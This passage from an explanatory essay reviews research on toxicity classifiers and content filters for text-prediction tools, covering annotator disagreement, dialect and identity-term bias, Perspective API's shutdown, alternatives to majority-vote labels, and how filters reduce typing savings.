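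Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets to test whether information about dialect or race affects the ratings. One group saw only the text, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third also saw the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

| What the annotators saw | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
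|---|---:|---:|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Information about dialect and information about race both significantly reduced ratings of how offensive a tweet would be to anyone, but only information about race significantly reduced ratings of how offensive it was to the annotators themselves. The instructions for both groups also said that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. Some annotators may have followed this hint, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of knowing the dialect. It does show that the same tweet can get a different label under different instructions. Annotators also disagree for reasons unrelated to the instructions, but a classifier learns only the final label.

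### The EU agency's own models

These studies date from 2017 to 2019, and language models have improved a lot since then. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), reports a later test. Most commercial classifiers were closed to outside testing, so FRA built nine of its own, using three designs in each of three languages. The simplest design counted words. The second started from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent how people use each word. The most advanced adapted an existing language model.

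FRA filled templates with identity terms, as Dixon and colleagues had done. On average, the English models flagged 60% of harmless sentences containing terms for Muslims, 51% of those containing "gay" and 38% of those containing "Jew". The following table gives the average score for the plain statement "I am …", using the masculine form in German and Italian.

| Identity | English | German | Italian |
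|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Buddhist | 11% | 18% | 30% |
| Christian | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Jewish | 33% | 18% | 67% |
| Muslim | 72% | 23% | 78% |

The German models gave all four statements similar scores, so a classifier doesn't inevitably treat "Muslim" as an insult. Much depends on the training text. FRA suggests that researchers may have collected some of it by searching for hatred of Muslims, which would make the word look more suspicious than it is in ordinary use.

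More advanced models were not consistently fairer. The English model based on word embeddings rated "I am Jewish" 5% likely to be offensive, but the one based on a language model rated it 86%. The language-model version also rated "I am a lesbian" 95%, almost entirely because of the word "lesbian". A language model carries associations from its own training text, which can either offset the skew in a set of labels or make it worse.

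The models also reacted to single words when judging real threats. In English and German, a sentence saying that the writer hates the idea of killing all members of a group tended to score higher than one endorsing the killing, apparently because the first contained "hate". Adding the word "Love" after "Kill all Europeans" lowered its score from 73% to 45%, so a filter with a 50% cut-off would not flag it.

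The terms with many false positives had fewer false negatives. The English models missed about 11–20% of the offensive sentences about Muslims, Jews and gay people but around half of those about most other groups. Members of the first three groups might even benefit from the extra flagging if a moderator checks every flagged post, but in a text predictor they would mostly lose suggestions.

FRA found a smaller gap by dialect than Sap and colleagues had. Its three English models wrongly flagged 3.3–3.8% of the harmless posts least likely to be in African American English and 5.1–6.2% of those most likely to be. FRA warned that its results might not apply to other classifiers, and its invented sentences are much simpler than real messages. The tests are mainly useful for showing that changing a classifier's design doesn't reliably remove what it has learned from skewed text. Separate evidence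 is needed to establish how often current services make such mistakes, and about whom.

### Why a topic is not an insult

Classifiers also differ in what they're meant to find. A toxicity classifier targets rudeness and abuse. In 2023 the writing-software company Grammarly released DeTexD, a set of labelled examples for detecting "delicate" text. This broader category includes emotionally charged or potentially upsetting passages that aren't toxic. A topic classifier sorts text by subject, such as health or religion, whatever its tone. The invented examples below show what each should flag if it works perfectly.

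| Text | Toxicity classifier | Delicate-text classifier | Health-topic classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pharmacy closes at six." | No | No | Yes |
| "I'm scared the cancer is back." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Nobody wants you here, you idiot." | Yes | Yes | No |

A provider that uses a topic classifier to prevent insults will make many mistakes even if the classifier always identifies the topic correctly. Suppose that 1,000 messages mention religion and 20 of them insult someone. A perfect religion classifier flags all 1,000, so 98% of the messages in which the provider blocks suggestions are harmless, such as one arranging a funeral at a mosque. The provider would also still offer suggestions in insults that don't mention religion, such as a message calling a colleague an idiot.

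A provider may have good reason to offer no suggestions after a message about cancer, but it should count the suggestions it blocks as a drawback of avoiding the topic, not as prevented insults.

Even a classifier that looks for insults has to distinguish between uses of the same word. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives two examples from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences. "We fought hard for queer rights" expresses solidarity, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack. The four models in the original 2021 HateCheck study correctly passed only about 18–40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but nearly all of those with harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contains plenty of friendly swearing but little friendly use of slurs.

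A guard model's written policy can spell out such distinctions, for example by allowing people to describe their own religion or sexuality, but the model still has to apply the rule correctly. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a word list to two current guard models, on how well they ranked harmful sentences above similar-looking harmless ones in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. The researchers conclude that software should judge what a message does instead of how it looks, but they haven't yet tested a system built on that principle. Two of them work for a company called Tuteliq.

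### The end of Perspective API

Perspective was for years the standard toxicity classifier, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. It will shut down on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, demand for standalone tools of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026 and isn't helping users move to another service.

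Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service and found that people often read too much into its scores. Perspective adjusted its scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in such a collection. In ordinary messages, of which perhaps 5% are toxic, the odds become

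(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.12

which is a chance of about 11%. A filter that blocks everything at 0.7 would then be wrong about most texts with exactly that score, though less often about texts with higher ones. Nor does the score measure severity, so a text at 0.9 isn't necessarily worse than one at 0.7.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without reliably announcing it. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. A filter with a fixed cut-off could therefore start flagging different text without any change by the provider's engineers. Because Jigsaw never documented who labelled its data, outsiders could measure the bias against African American English but not determine its cause. Less open competitors may be no better than Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues add that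 Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about them, including its own finding about "I am a gay man".

The available replacements for Perspective have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but the model behind its "latest" label can change, as Perspective's did. Anyone can download the guard models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and keep them unchanged, which solves that problem as long as the operator also records each change to the policy.

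### When the model softens the wording itself

A language model can also do some of the filtering as it writes, without a separate classifier. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to paraphrase each of 23,347 sentences three times. The sentences contained slang, slurs or other sensitive expressions, and the requests did not specify a tone. The model openly refused only 232 of about 70,000 requests.

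Ten language experts then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. The four rating levels were formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases that stayed at that level |
|---|---:|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% |
| Informal | 51.8% |
| Derogatory | 37.9% |
| Taboo | 15.6% |

51.6% of the taboo sentences became informal, and 58.9% of the derogatory ones became informal or polite. Taboo sentences fell by an average of 1.7 levels, while polite sentences rose by 0.16. Inconsistent ratings would cause some movement away from both ends of the scale, because sentences there can move in only one direction, but they alone are unlikely to produce such a large difference.

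Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful language. That is plausible, but they didn't compare GPT-4o-mini with a version without it. A paraphrase has to replace some words, and the nearest substitute for a slur is often a milder word, so even a model without safety training might soften some sentences. Newer models may also behave differently.

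In one example, a question about HIV opened by addressing the reader with a homophobic slur, which the model changed to "individual". The paraphrase removed whatever affection or abuse the writer intended. The same kind of change could do real damage when an employee asks for help with a complaint that quotes what a manager called her. A blocked suggestion leaves her words unchanged, but a softened paraphrase may remove the evidence and still read fluently. She can restore the quotation if she compares the two versions, but this is harder in a long draft than in a single sentence.

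## Whose judgement the labels record

A label such as "toxic" records what certain people thought of a text when they followed certain instructions. Someone wrote a definition of harm, hired annotators, merged their answers and picked a cut-off. A different choice at any of these steps can change which suggestions a writer sees, even if the classifier reproduces its labels perfectly.

### How ten opinions become one label

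Definitions of harm vary in scope. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, used Google's usual definition, which covers comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion, but doesn't specify which people. Das, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Mod-Guide*, looked instead for speech that dismisses or misrepresents a minority's culture or beliefs, even without open hostility. "Hindus should not worship idols" fits their definition, but an annotator could reasonably decide that it doesn't fit Google's.

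The choice of annotators narrows the range of opinion further. In Goyal and colleagues' study, a contractor hired English speakers aged 18 to 35 in the United States, who had to score at least 75% on a screening test. Such a test excludes careless people, but also people who disagree with the answers Google considers correct. Google therefore left ambiguous examples about the groups in the study out of the test.

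Suppose ten annotators judge a post in which someone greets a friend with a reclaimed slur. Three of them use the word this way themselves and call the post harmless. The other seven flag it, so a majority vote labels the post "toxic". If the engineers keep only the final label, nobody can later tell that the annotators disagreed. The classifier learns to flag the greeting, and the people most likely to lose text suggestions are those who use the word as the three annotators do.

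Adding annotators to a panel makes this worse. If 30% of the available annotators use the word and everyone votes as above, a random panel of three will call the greeting harmless 22% of the time, a panel of 11 only 8% of the time, and a panel of 101 almost never. Larger panels produce more consistent labels because they outvote the minority more reliably.

Engineers could keep the proportion, 0.7, as the label. A classifier that learned it exactly would flag the greeting at a cut-off of 0.6 and pass it at 0.8, so whoever sets the cut-off would make the decision. Researchers also set cut-offs when they turn a scale into a yes-or-no label. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an experiment that counts any score above zero as toxic or hateful, so the lowest score above zero gets the same label as the highest.

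### What predicts an annotator's answer

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their own beliefs. The posts expressed prejudice against Black people, used African American English or contained ordinary swearing. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the belief score accounts for about a third of the variation between annotators. Political leaning accounts for about a fifth, with conservatives giving lower ratings.

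The annotators' race mattered less. Black annotators rated the prejudiced posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white annotators 3.59, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. They also didn't differ significantly on posts in African American English, though the researchers had expected them to. Only about 83 of the 641 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

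In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which contained slurs. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did. They also rated posts with a reclaimed slur as significantly more racist. A provider that recruits equal numbers of Black and white annotators but ignores their beliefs may therefore still get lopsided labels.

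Goyal and colleagues compared three groups of annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and people who were neither. Five people from each group rated each of 25,500 news comments. The average differences were small. LGBTQ annotators had less than 5% higher odds of calling a comment toxic than the third group, and African Americans showed no significant difference. African Americans had 40% higher odds than the third group of calling a comment a threat, but were slightly less likely to call one an insult.

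In these averages, disagreements in opposite directions largely cancel out. On 12.4% of comments, the average ratings of African Americans and the third group differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned a social group, compared with 49.5% of the comments on which the averages matched exactly. Some of the large gaps must be due to chance, because two sets of five people from the same group would also differ sometimes. Even so, raters seem to disagree most about the texts on which classifiers already make many of their mistakes.

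Newer work also finds that toxicity labels depend on who is asked. According to *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. For content about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, outsiders overestimated and underestimated harm about equally often. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links sharply split toxicity labels to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examined. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns that a group's average doesn't reliably predict any one member's judgement.

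That warning applies to the ten annotators above, because the example assumes that all three people who use the slur agree about the greeting. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people judge posts containing a slur that others have used against their own community. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.21 for a sexist slur, 0.15 for a homophobic one and 0.06 for a racist one.

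Agreement was barely higher when annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group. The study was small, recruited annotators through networks of AI researchers and gave them no training, which may have lowered agreement. The posts also lacked the context that people use to judge a slur, but real training data usually lacks it too. Chance and colleagues found that, except for the sexist slur, Perspective's scores matched group members' answers better when the members assumed an outsider had written the post than when they assumed another member had.

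### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

A provider can avoid collecting labels by buying a ready-made filter, but it then relies on someone else's judgement. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran seven systems on the same 1.3 million English sentences. The systems were Perspective, two dedicated moderation services and four general language models. The researchers asked the language models to detect hate speech but didn't give them a definition of it. They built about 960,000 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. The remaining sentences were positive or neutral.

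The systems agreed most about hateful sentences on sexual orientation, gender or race, and least about those on education, class or special interests, such as animal rights activism. This is partly because sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores near the top have less room to differ. The systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

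A score of 0.6 from one system may not mean the same as 0.6 from another, so some of these differences may reflect how the systems scale their scores rather than what they judge to be hateful. Comparing scores for two groups within each system avoids this problem. The table shows average scores for the same hateful sentences about two different groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---:|---:|
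| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's moderation service scored the sentences about Christians almost twice as high as those about "woke people", while the other systems gave the two groups fairly similar scores. Even GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, had a much smaller gap. A difference in scale can't easily explain the moderation service's larger gap. The service apparently gives much more weight to whether the target is a religious group, which the law often protects, or a political one.

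The systems diverged most over positive sentences that contained a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores of 0.855 to 0.998, and OpenAI's moderation service gave 0.018 to 0.142. Claude in effect treats the slur as hateful in any sentence, while OpenAI's service lets a friendly sentence outweigh it. Annotators also disagree about whether a slur makes a friendly sentence hateful. When positive sentences contained no slur, most systems averaged below 0.02, although Mistral's service and Perspective averaged around 0.1.

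These results suggest that the systems roughly agree that abuse of well-known protected groups is hateful and plain praise is not, but they draw the boundary between the two in different places. The experiment deliberately left hate speech undefined, so it shows the default standard that each company's training produces. Language models given the same detailed written policy might agree more closely. The test sentences were also artificial, and newer versions have since replaced most of these models.

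In the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Lelkes calls technology companies "de facto arbiters" of permissible speech who follow no consistent standard. He and Fasching recommend shared benchmarks, with the same decision boundary for every group. This would make filters more predictable, since a writer's suggestions would no longer depend on which filter the provider bought. But somebody would have to label the benchmark, and their mistakes would appear in every product.

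### Tools that correct the writer's own words

Filters withhold suggestions, but some tools comment on words the writer has already chosen. For example, an optional check in Microsoft's Editor suggests "firefighter" for "fireman". Besides gender, it covers wording that may reflect bias about age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or ethnicity, as well as outdated or sensitive geopolitical terms. Microsoft presents the check as a way to point out blind spots.

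The case for such a tool is that people can't avoid a hurtful word if they don't know it hurts. Unlike a silent filter, the tool shows which wording it flagged and offers an alternative, so the writer can disagree with it. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled people assessed comments on ableist wording, meaning wording that demeans disabled people. One participant from the blind community said, "I learned that I can be ableist without even realizing it." Others were also surprised by what they had missed, which suggests that a busy manager could overlook such wording too.

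Critics can reply that "fireman" isn't a mistake, and that a suggestion from a spelling and grammar checker looks like a correction. People who value traditional usage may reasonably see the list of replacements as one side's view, especially when a company with over 200 million Office users maintains it. Some people the tool is supposed to protect also object. A deaf participant in Smith and colleagues' study wrote, "Stop trying to force people to use one set of 'acceptable' language". Another, who had a mental health condition, thought diluted wording played down what people go through.

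Not flagging a word is also a judgement, and either choice will be wrong for some users. At launch, Editor did not flag "they" when it referred to one person, so it didn't mark nonbinary people's pronoun as wrong. Susan Hendrich, a manager on the project, called this a good first step but worried that, without a warning, a job applicant could use "they" by mistake and lose the job.

These tools are easiest to justify when the writer has chosen to turn on the check and gets a reason with each suggestion. They are much harder to justify if a school or employer requires the check, or if the writer is describing her own life. Microsoft's announcement reports no test of whether readers felt less hurt by the revised text, so the main benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

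### When the affected community sets the standard

One response to the charge of imposing usage is to let the people concerned decide. Smith and colleagues recruited 110 disabled people who had a university degree and some training in diversity or disability issues. Each read a short story by GPT-4o about a character with a disability like their own and marked any ableist wording. In one story, Emily, who is blind, feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of fresh coffee fills the room. A third of participants called the sentence ableist, because praise for making coffee suggests low expectations of blind people.

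A majority vote would have discarded this objection. The researchers instead kept any phrase that at least two participants in a group of 15 to 18 had marked for a similar reason. This rule lets a minority flag a text, which works for the example of Emily's coffee. With the reclaimed slur, however, the minority wants the text to pass, and two objections would be enough to overrule them. No fixed number of votes therefore protects minorities in both cases.

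Agreement was again limited. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about an intellectual or learning disability. A second group of 106 disabled people then compared the merged human comments with comments by GPT-4o, believing that both came from AI. They agreed with each set about 72% of the time, but 44% preferred GPT-4o's comments overall and 23% preferred the human ones.

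Participants praised GPT-4o mainly for its clear and consistent style, which doesn't show that it understands ableism better than disabled people do. The human version read less smoothly because it combined remarks from many people, which the researchers had condensed with GPT-4o's help. Some participants also complained that GPT-4o removed too much, including a mention of a character's deafness.

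Das and colleagues worked with 11 Hindus and 11 members of the Indigenous Chakma people in Bangladesh. Over a month, the participants collected 132 examples of speech that they found insensitive but the majority often dismissed as harmless, and explained what was wrong with each. When someone enters a text, the Mod-Guide software searches this collection for similar examples and passes them to GPT-4 with the explanations.

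One example was a remark telling people who wanted the army to leave the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where most Chakma live, that they didn't know how little they knew. Without the community's explanations, GPT-4 found nothing hurtful or insensitive in it. When given those explanations, it called the remark dismissive and suggested an invitation to discuss the matter. An expert on Indigenous issues found the second answer more accurate. A supporter of the army's presence might reply that the remark is blunt political argument and that the second answer favours one side.

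Das and colleagues tested the system on examples from the same collection, so it could look up the explanation for the very post it was judging. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 can use a community's explanation, but not that it will recognise an insult without one. The researchers also did not measure how often the system flagged harmless remarks. A community's standard also depends on who takes part. Most of the Hindu participants came from underprivileged castes, which the researchers welcomed as a counterweight to high-caste interpretations of Hinduism.

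### Disagreement about what is fair

People also disagree about how software should respond to an inoffensive message. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, asked 491 crowdworkers in the United States whether suggested replies should change with the names, parental terms, countries, dialect or informal style in a message. Some wanted the same replies whoever was writing, while others wanted replies to adapt, for example by being less casual with a father than with a friend.

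More participants favoured adapting replies to style than to names. Similar shares said replies should "always" and "never" adapt to dialect. The 14 participants who spoke African American English were more likely than others to want replies that adapted to it, though the sample is too small to establish much. A reply in the sender's dialect may feel natural between friends, but some participants thought it could offend if it came from software. When participants wrote their own replies to messages in the dialect, they almost never imitated it.

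The participants also disagreed about whether software should infer gender from a name. About 39% of those who saw messages with names said it never should, while others chose replies that did. Gmail's ban on gendered pronouns would suit the first group but frustrate people who chose those replies.

People disagreed even about withholding replies. Lucy and colleagues tested deployed systems and found that, for most country names, a message containing the name got no suggested replies. They say this can imply that some groups need the service less. But when participants rejected a reply because it wrongly assumed a parental relationship, they wanted the system to block it in 80.7% of cases. An annotator who rates a blank as "fair" may therefore mean that it treats everyone equally or that it avoids a bad guess, and a developer can't tell what the rating supports without asking which.

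### Alternatives to majority vote

Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve disagreement among labellers. The table shows how each would work for the greeting with the reclaimed slur, on the same assumption that the people who use the word agree with each other.

| Rule | Result | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Flagged, 7 to 3 | Who the ten annotators are |
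| Separate prediction for each annotator | Seven flags and three passes | How to combine them |
| Jury of six who use the word and four who don't | Passed, 6 to 4 | Who sits on the jury |
| "Controversial" unless eight agree | Controversial | Whether to show or withhold such texts |
| Filter set by the writer | Depends on her setting | The default, and what readers should receive |

In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran proposed a model that predicts each annotator's answer separately instead of learning only the majority's. Engineers can then distinguish a text that splits people from one that everybody finds mildly rude. The method needs many answers from each person, and it covers only the people who labelled the data. A text predictor must still turn the separate predictions into one decision to show or withhold a suggestion.

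Some researchers try to fill the gaps with demographic information. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a prompt that asks a language model to rate comments as a person with a given background would. The prompt's sample answer calls a comment harmful because it targets "individuals of my demographic". This method is cheap and covers groups missing from the data, but it encourages the model to produce ratings as if members of a group thought alike, and Chance and colleagues found that they do not.

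In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the operator specifies what kinds of people should sit on a jury and in what proportions. The system then draws matching annotators from its data, predicts how each would vote and reports the jury's verdict. In the researchers' field test, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of classifications.

The advantage is that anyone can see and criticise who is on the jury. But whoever chooses the jurors can also choose the result, and a person's group membership doesn't reliably predict their vote. If three of the six jurors who use the slur flagged this greeting, perhaps because they couldn't tell who wrote it, the jury would flag it 7 to 3, the same result as before.

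Adding a third label, "controversial", at least avoids presenting disputed judgements as a consensus. The label could help a moderator, who can look at the text again, but a text predictor has to work immediately. If the provider withholds suggestions for controversial text, the filter will block more than it did under majority vote. This would probably affect mostly people who write about social groups, since Goyal and colleagues found more disagreement over comments that mention such groups.

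One alternative is to let each person set their own filter. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) argue that no single boundary can capture harm for everyone. They interviewed 12 people who are distressed by ordinary content, including a woman who, after a miscarriage, found a friend's pregnancy announcement devastating. Their browser extension lets users describe in their own words what they want to avoid, then blurs, redraws or rewrites only that part of a post. They report that it gave people a greater sense of control and safety.

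An email program could similarly let a woman switch off suggestions about babies, or allow a reclaimed slur that she uses with friends. But she would have to tell the provider something very private, and people who never open the settings would still get the provider's default.

The browser extension changes only what its own user sees, whereas an accepted suggestion is sent to someone else. A recipient who never agreed to the writer's settings may receive a stereotype that the writer accepted without much thought. One reasonable compromise would be to let writers relax the filter for words they type themselves, but not for words the software adds. A woman who greets a friend with a reclaimed slur would then get suggestions for the rest of the sentence, but the software would never introduce the slur itself. The post-filter would have to assess what the continuation adds, which is harder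 than checking the whole sentence. The provider would also still be deciding for the recipient what the software may add.

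## Measuring what a filter costs in usefulness and equal treatment

The number of useful suggestions a writer loses to a filter depends partly on what she types and what the predictor would have offered, so a classifier's error rate on labelled texts isn't enough to estimate it. Vashishtha and colleagues measured the loss directly in 2023 by adding filters to a working text predictor. They also checked whether the filtered predictor treated social groups equally.

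### A simulated typist

The researchers' predictor was a language model with 128 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it on Wikipedia, news and other web text, then on Reddit conversations and a collection of emails. It had no built-in filter, so they could compare its output with and without each filter.

In the experiment, a program simulated a user typing by feeding finished sentences to the predictor one character at a time. When the predictor's confidence was high enough, it offered a continuation. If the continuation matched the next characters in the sentence, the program accepted it and skipped to its end. Otherwise, the program typed the next character.

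Suppose the sentence is "See you tomorrow." After "See y" the predictor offers "ou soon", which the program rejects. After "See you t" it offers "omorrow.", which the program accepts. The program has typed nine characters and accepted eight.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Trigger rate | Share of typed characters after which a prediction appears | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Match rate | Share of displayed predictions that match what the writer meant | 1 of 2 (50%) |
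| Character savings | Accepted characters as a share of the finished text | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Leakage ratio | Share of displayed predictions that are harmful | 0 of 2 (0%) |

A simulation is easy to run and repeat, but real writers are less strict about which suggestions they accept. Goren, Kalinsky and colleagues (2024) use the same shortcut in *ChaI-TeA*, an Amazon benchmark for completing messages to chatbots, and acknowledge that people may accept wording they hadn't planned. Suggestions also change what people write, but the test messages came from people who saw none. Character savings don't account for the time writers spend reading suggestions.

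### Templates and four levels of harm

Ordinary text contains too few insults to test a filter thoroughly. Thirteen volunteers therefore wrote sentence templates, such as "All [nationality] should be [violent verb]", and lists of words to fill them. The templates covered religion, race and ethnicity; nationality and region; sexual orientation and gender identity; and insults to individuals. The volunteers graded severity on four levels:

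- **Innocuous:** not offensive in any context.
- **Weakly sensitive:** offensive only in special contexts, such as a false statement that is not necessarily divisive.
- **Strongly sensitive:** offensive in many contexts.
- **Toxic:** offensive in almost all cases.

This, together with templates from two earlier projects, produced about 622,000 sentences, 90% of them toxic or strongly sensitive. The researchers added 7,500 sentences from Amazon reviews as a sample of more ordinary writing. Nobody labelled the reviews for harm, so they can show how much extra typing a filter causes but not how much harm it prevents.

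The predictor often continued a template differently from its original wording, so two of the volunteers independently graded each new kind of continuation. They chose the same level 44% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.213 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.691 when neighbouring levels counted as agreement, so most disagreements were by a single step.

A one-level difference in rating can still change the leakage ratio, which counts toxic and strongly sensitive predictions as harmful and the other two levels as acceptable. Kappa for that division was only 0.473. All 13 volunteers were of Indian descent, and most were Hindu. Other people might have drawn the boundary elsewhere, especially for remarks about groups that are rare in India. The researchers acknowledge this possible bias, but found similar trends with other teams' templates.

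### How much help each filter removed

The researchers tested Microsoft's in-house blocklist, Perspective and three open classifiers, each as a pre-filter, a post-filter and both. One of the classifiers, HateBERT, was trained on text from communities that Reddit banned. The table gives average character savings across the four test sets and leakage ratios for three kinds of template.

| Filter | Character savings | Leakage, nationality | Leakage, religion | Leakage, sexual orientation |
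|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 12.73% | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Blocklist | 6.37% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| HateBERT | 10.67% | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Perspective | 12.29% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

In a text of 1,000 characters, the unfiltered predictor would supply about 127 of the characters, compared with 64 with the blocklist and 123 with Perspective. The blocklist nearly eliminated harmful predictions about nationality, while Perspective barely reduced them. The blocklist was least effective on predictions about sexual orientation, presumably because it lacked some of the relevant terms.

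However, the average overstates how much less useful the blocklist made predictions for ordinary writers. Three of the four test sets consist of templates, most of them offensive. The simulation counts a correct prediction as useful even when it completes an insult, so blocking that prediction counts as a loss. On the largest set of templates, the blocklist reduced character savings by 77%.

The Amazon reviews give a better estimate. On these, the blocklist reduced character savings by 31% according to the counts in the paper's appendix, or 35% according to the main text. The three open classifiers reduced savings by less than 3%. The paper has no separate figure for Perspective on the reviews. Losing a third of the savings is still a large loss when most product reviews presumably contain nothing offensive.

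A team that monitored only the match rate would have missed this loss and thought the blocklist had slightly improved the product. On the reviews, the match rate rose from 51.2% to 51.9% with the blocklist, while the number of predictions per 100 words fell from 33.6 to 23.2. The match rate covers only predictions that appear, so a filter can remove a third of the good ones without lowering it.

The blocklist's effect also depended on the stage at which it acted. On the reviews, it reduced character savings by 14% as a pre-filter, 21% as a post-filter and 31% as both, so the two stages must have caught mostly different cases. That is surprising, because a post-filter also checks the typed text. The researchers say their blocklist filters differed between the two stages but don't explain how.

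The leakage ratio can also mislead. For religion, a classifier called TweetEval raised it from 0.39 to 0.41, although fewer harmful predictions appeared. For example, if 390 of 1,000 predictions are harmful and a filter removes 103 of those along with 197 harmless ones, 287 of the remaining 700 are harmful. The writer sees fewer harmful predictions, but their share of the total has risen from 39% to 41%.

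The experiment also doesn't show that blocklists are inherently safer than classifiers. Perspective flagged only about 1% of the texts that the blocklist flagged, so the experiment compared a very strict filter with a very lenient one. A fairer test would adjust each classifier's cut-off until it let through as much harm as the blocklist, then compare the typing saved.

### Harm that no single word reveals

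"You don't look like a Mexican" contains no offensive word, but it implies that all Mexicans look a certain way, and perhaps that telling someone they look different is a compliment. A post-filter for abuse has to detect this implication to block the remark.

Researchers call such remarks microaggressions. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) notes that they are often unintentional and depend on context, and that moderators have clearer guidelines for hate speech than for microaggressions. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that implicit harm is harder to label and detect than slurs and open insults.

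Vashishtha and colleagues' results by severity fit this explanation. HateBERT reduced toxic predictions from 10.4% to 4.9% of those displayed, but strongly sensitive ones only from 4.7% to 4.3%. The other classifiers were no better with strongly sensitive predictions. The blocklist reduced both shares by about 90%.

The blocklist stopped "All Palestinian should be imprisoned", which the classifiers TweetEval and HateXplain missed. It did not do so by detecting what the sentence implied, since it also stopped "All Azerbaijani should be thankful", which no classifier flagged.

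False statements are another problem for a filter designed to detect abuse. The researchers give "Christians pray to Allah" as a factual error that some readers might find harmful or divisive. Even this example is debatable, because Arabic-speaking Christians use "Allah", the Arabic word for God. A filter designed to block religious errors would have to account for this, and would sometimes have to favor some believers' views over others'.

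A current guard model may well understand why the remark about Mexicans is offensive, but it may be too slow for sentence completion.

### Putting equal treatment into a number

To compare groups, the researchers borrowed a formula from computer networking. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, wanted a single number for how evenly a system shares something among its users. If n users receive the amounts x₁ to xₙ, Jain's index is

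J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / [n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)]

Dividing the top and bottom by n² turns the top into the square of the mean and the bottom into the mean of the squares. The mean of the squares always equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

J = mean² / (mean² + variance)

If everyone receives the same amount, the variance is zero and the index is 1. If k of the n users share everything equally and the rest receive nothing, the index is k/n. For example, if 10 of 100 users receive two dollars each and the rest receive nothing, the index is 0.10.

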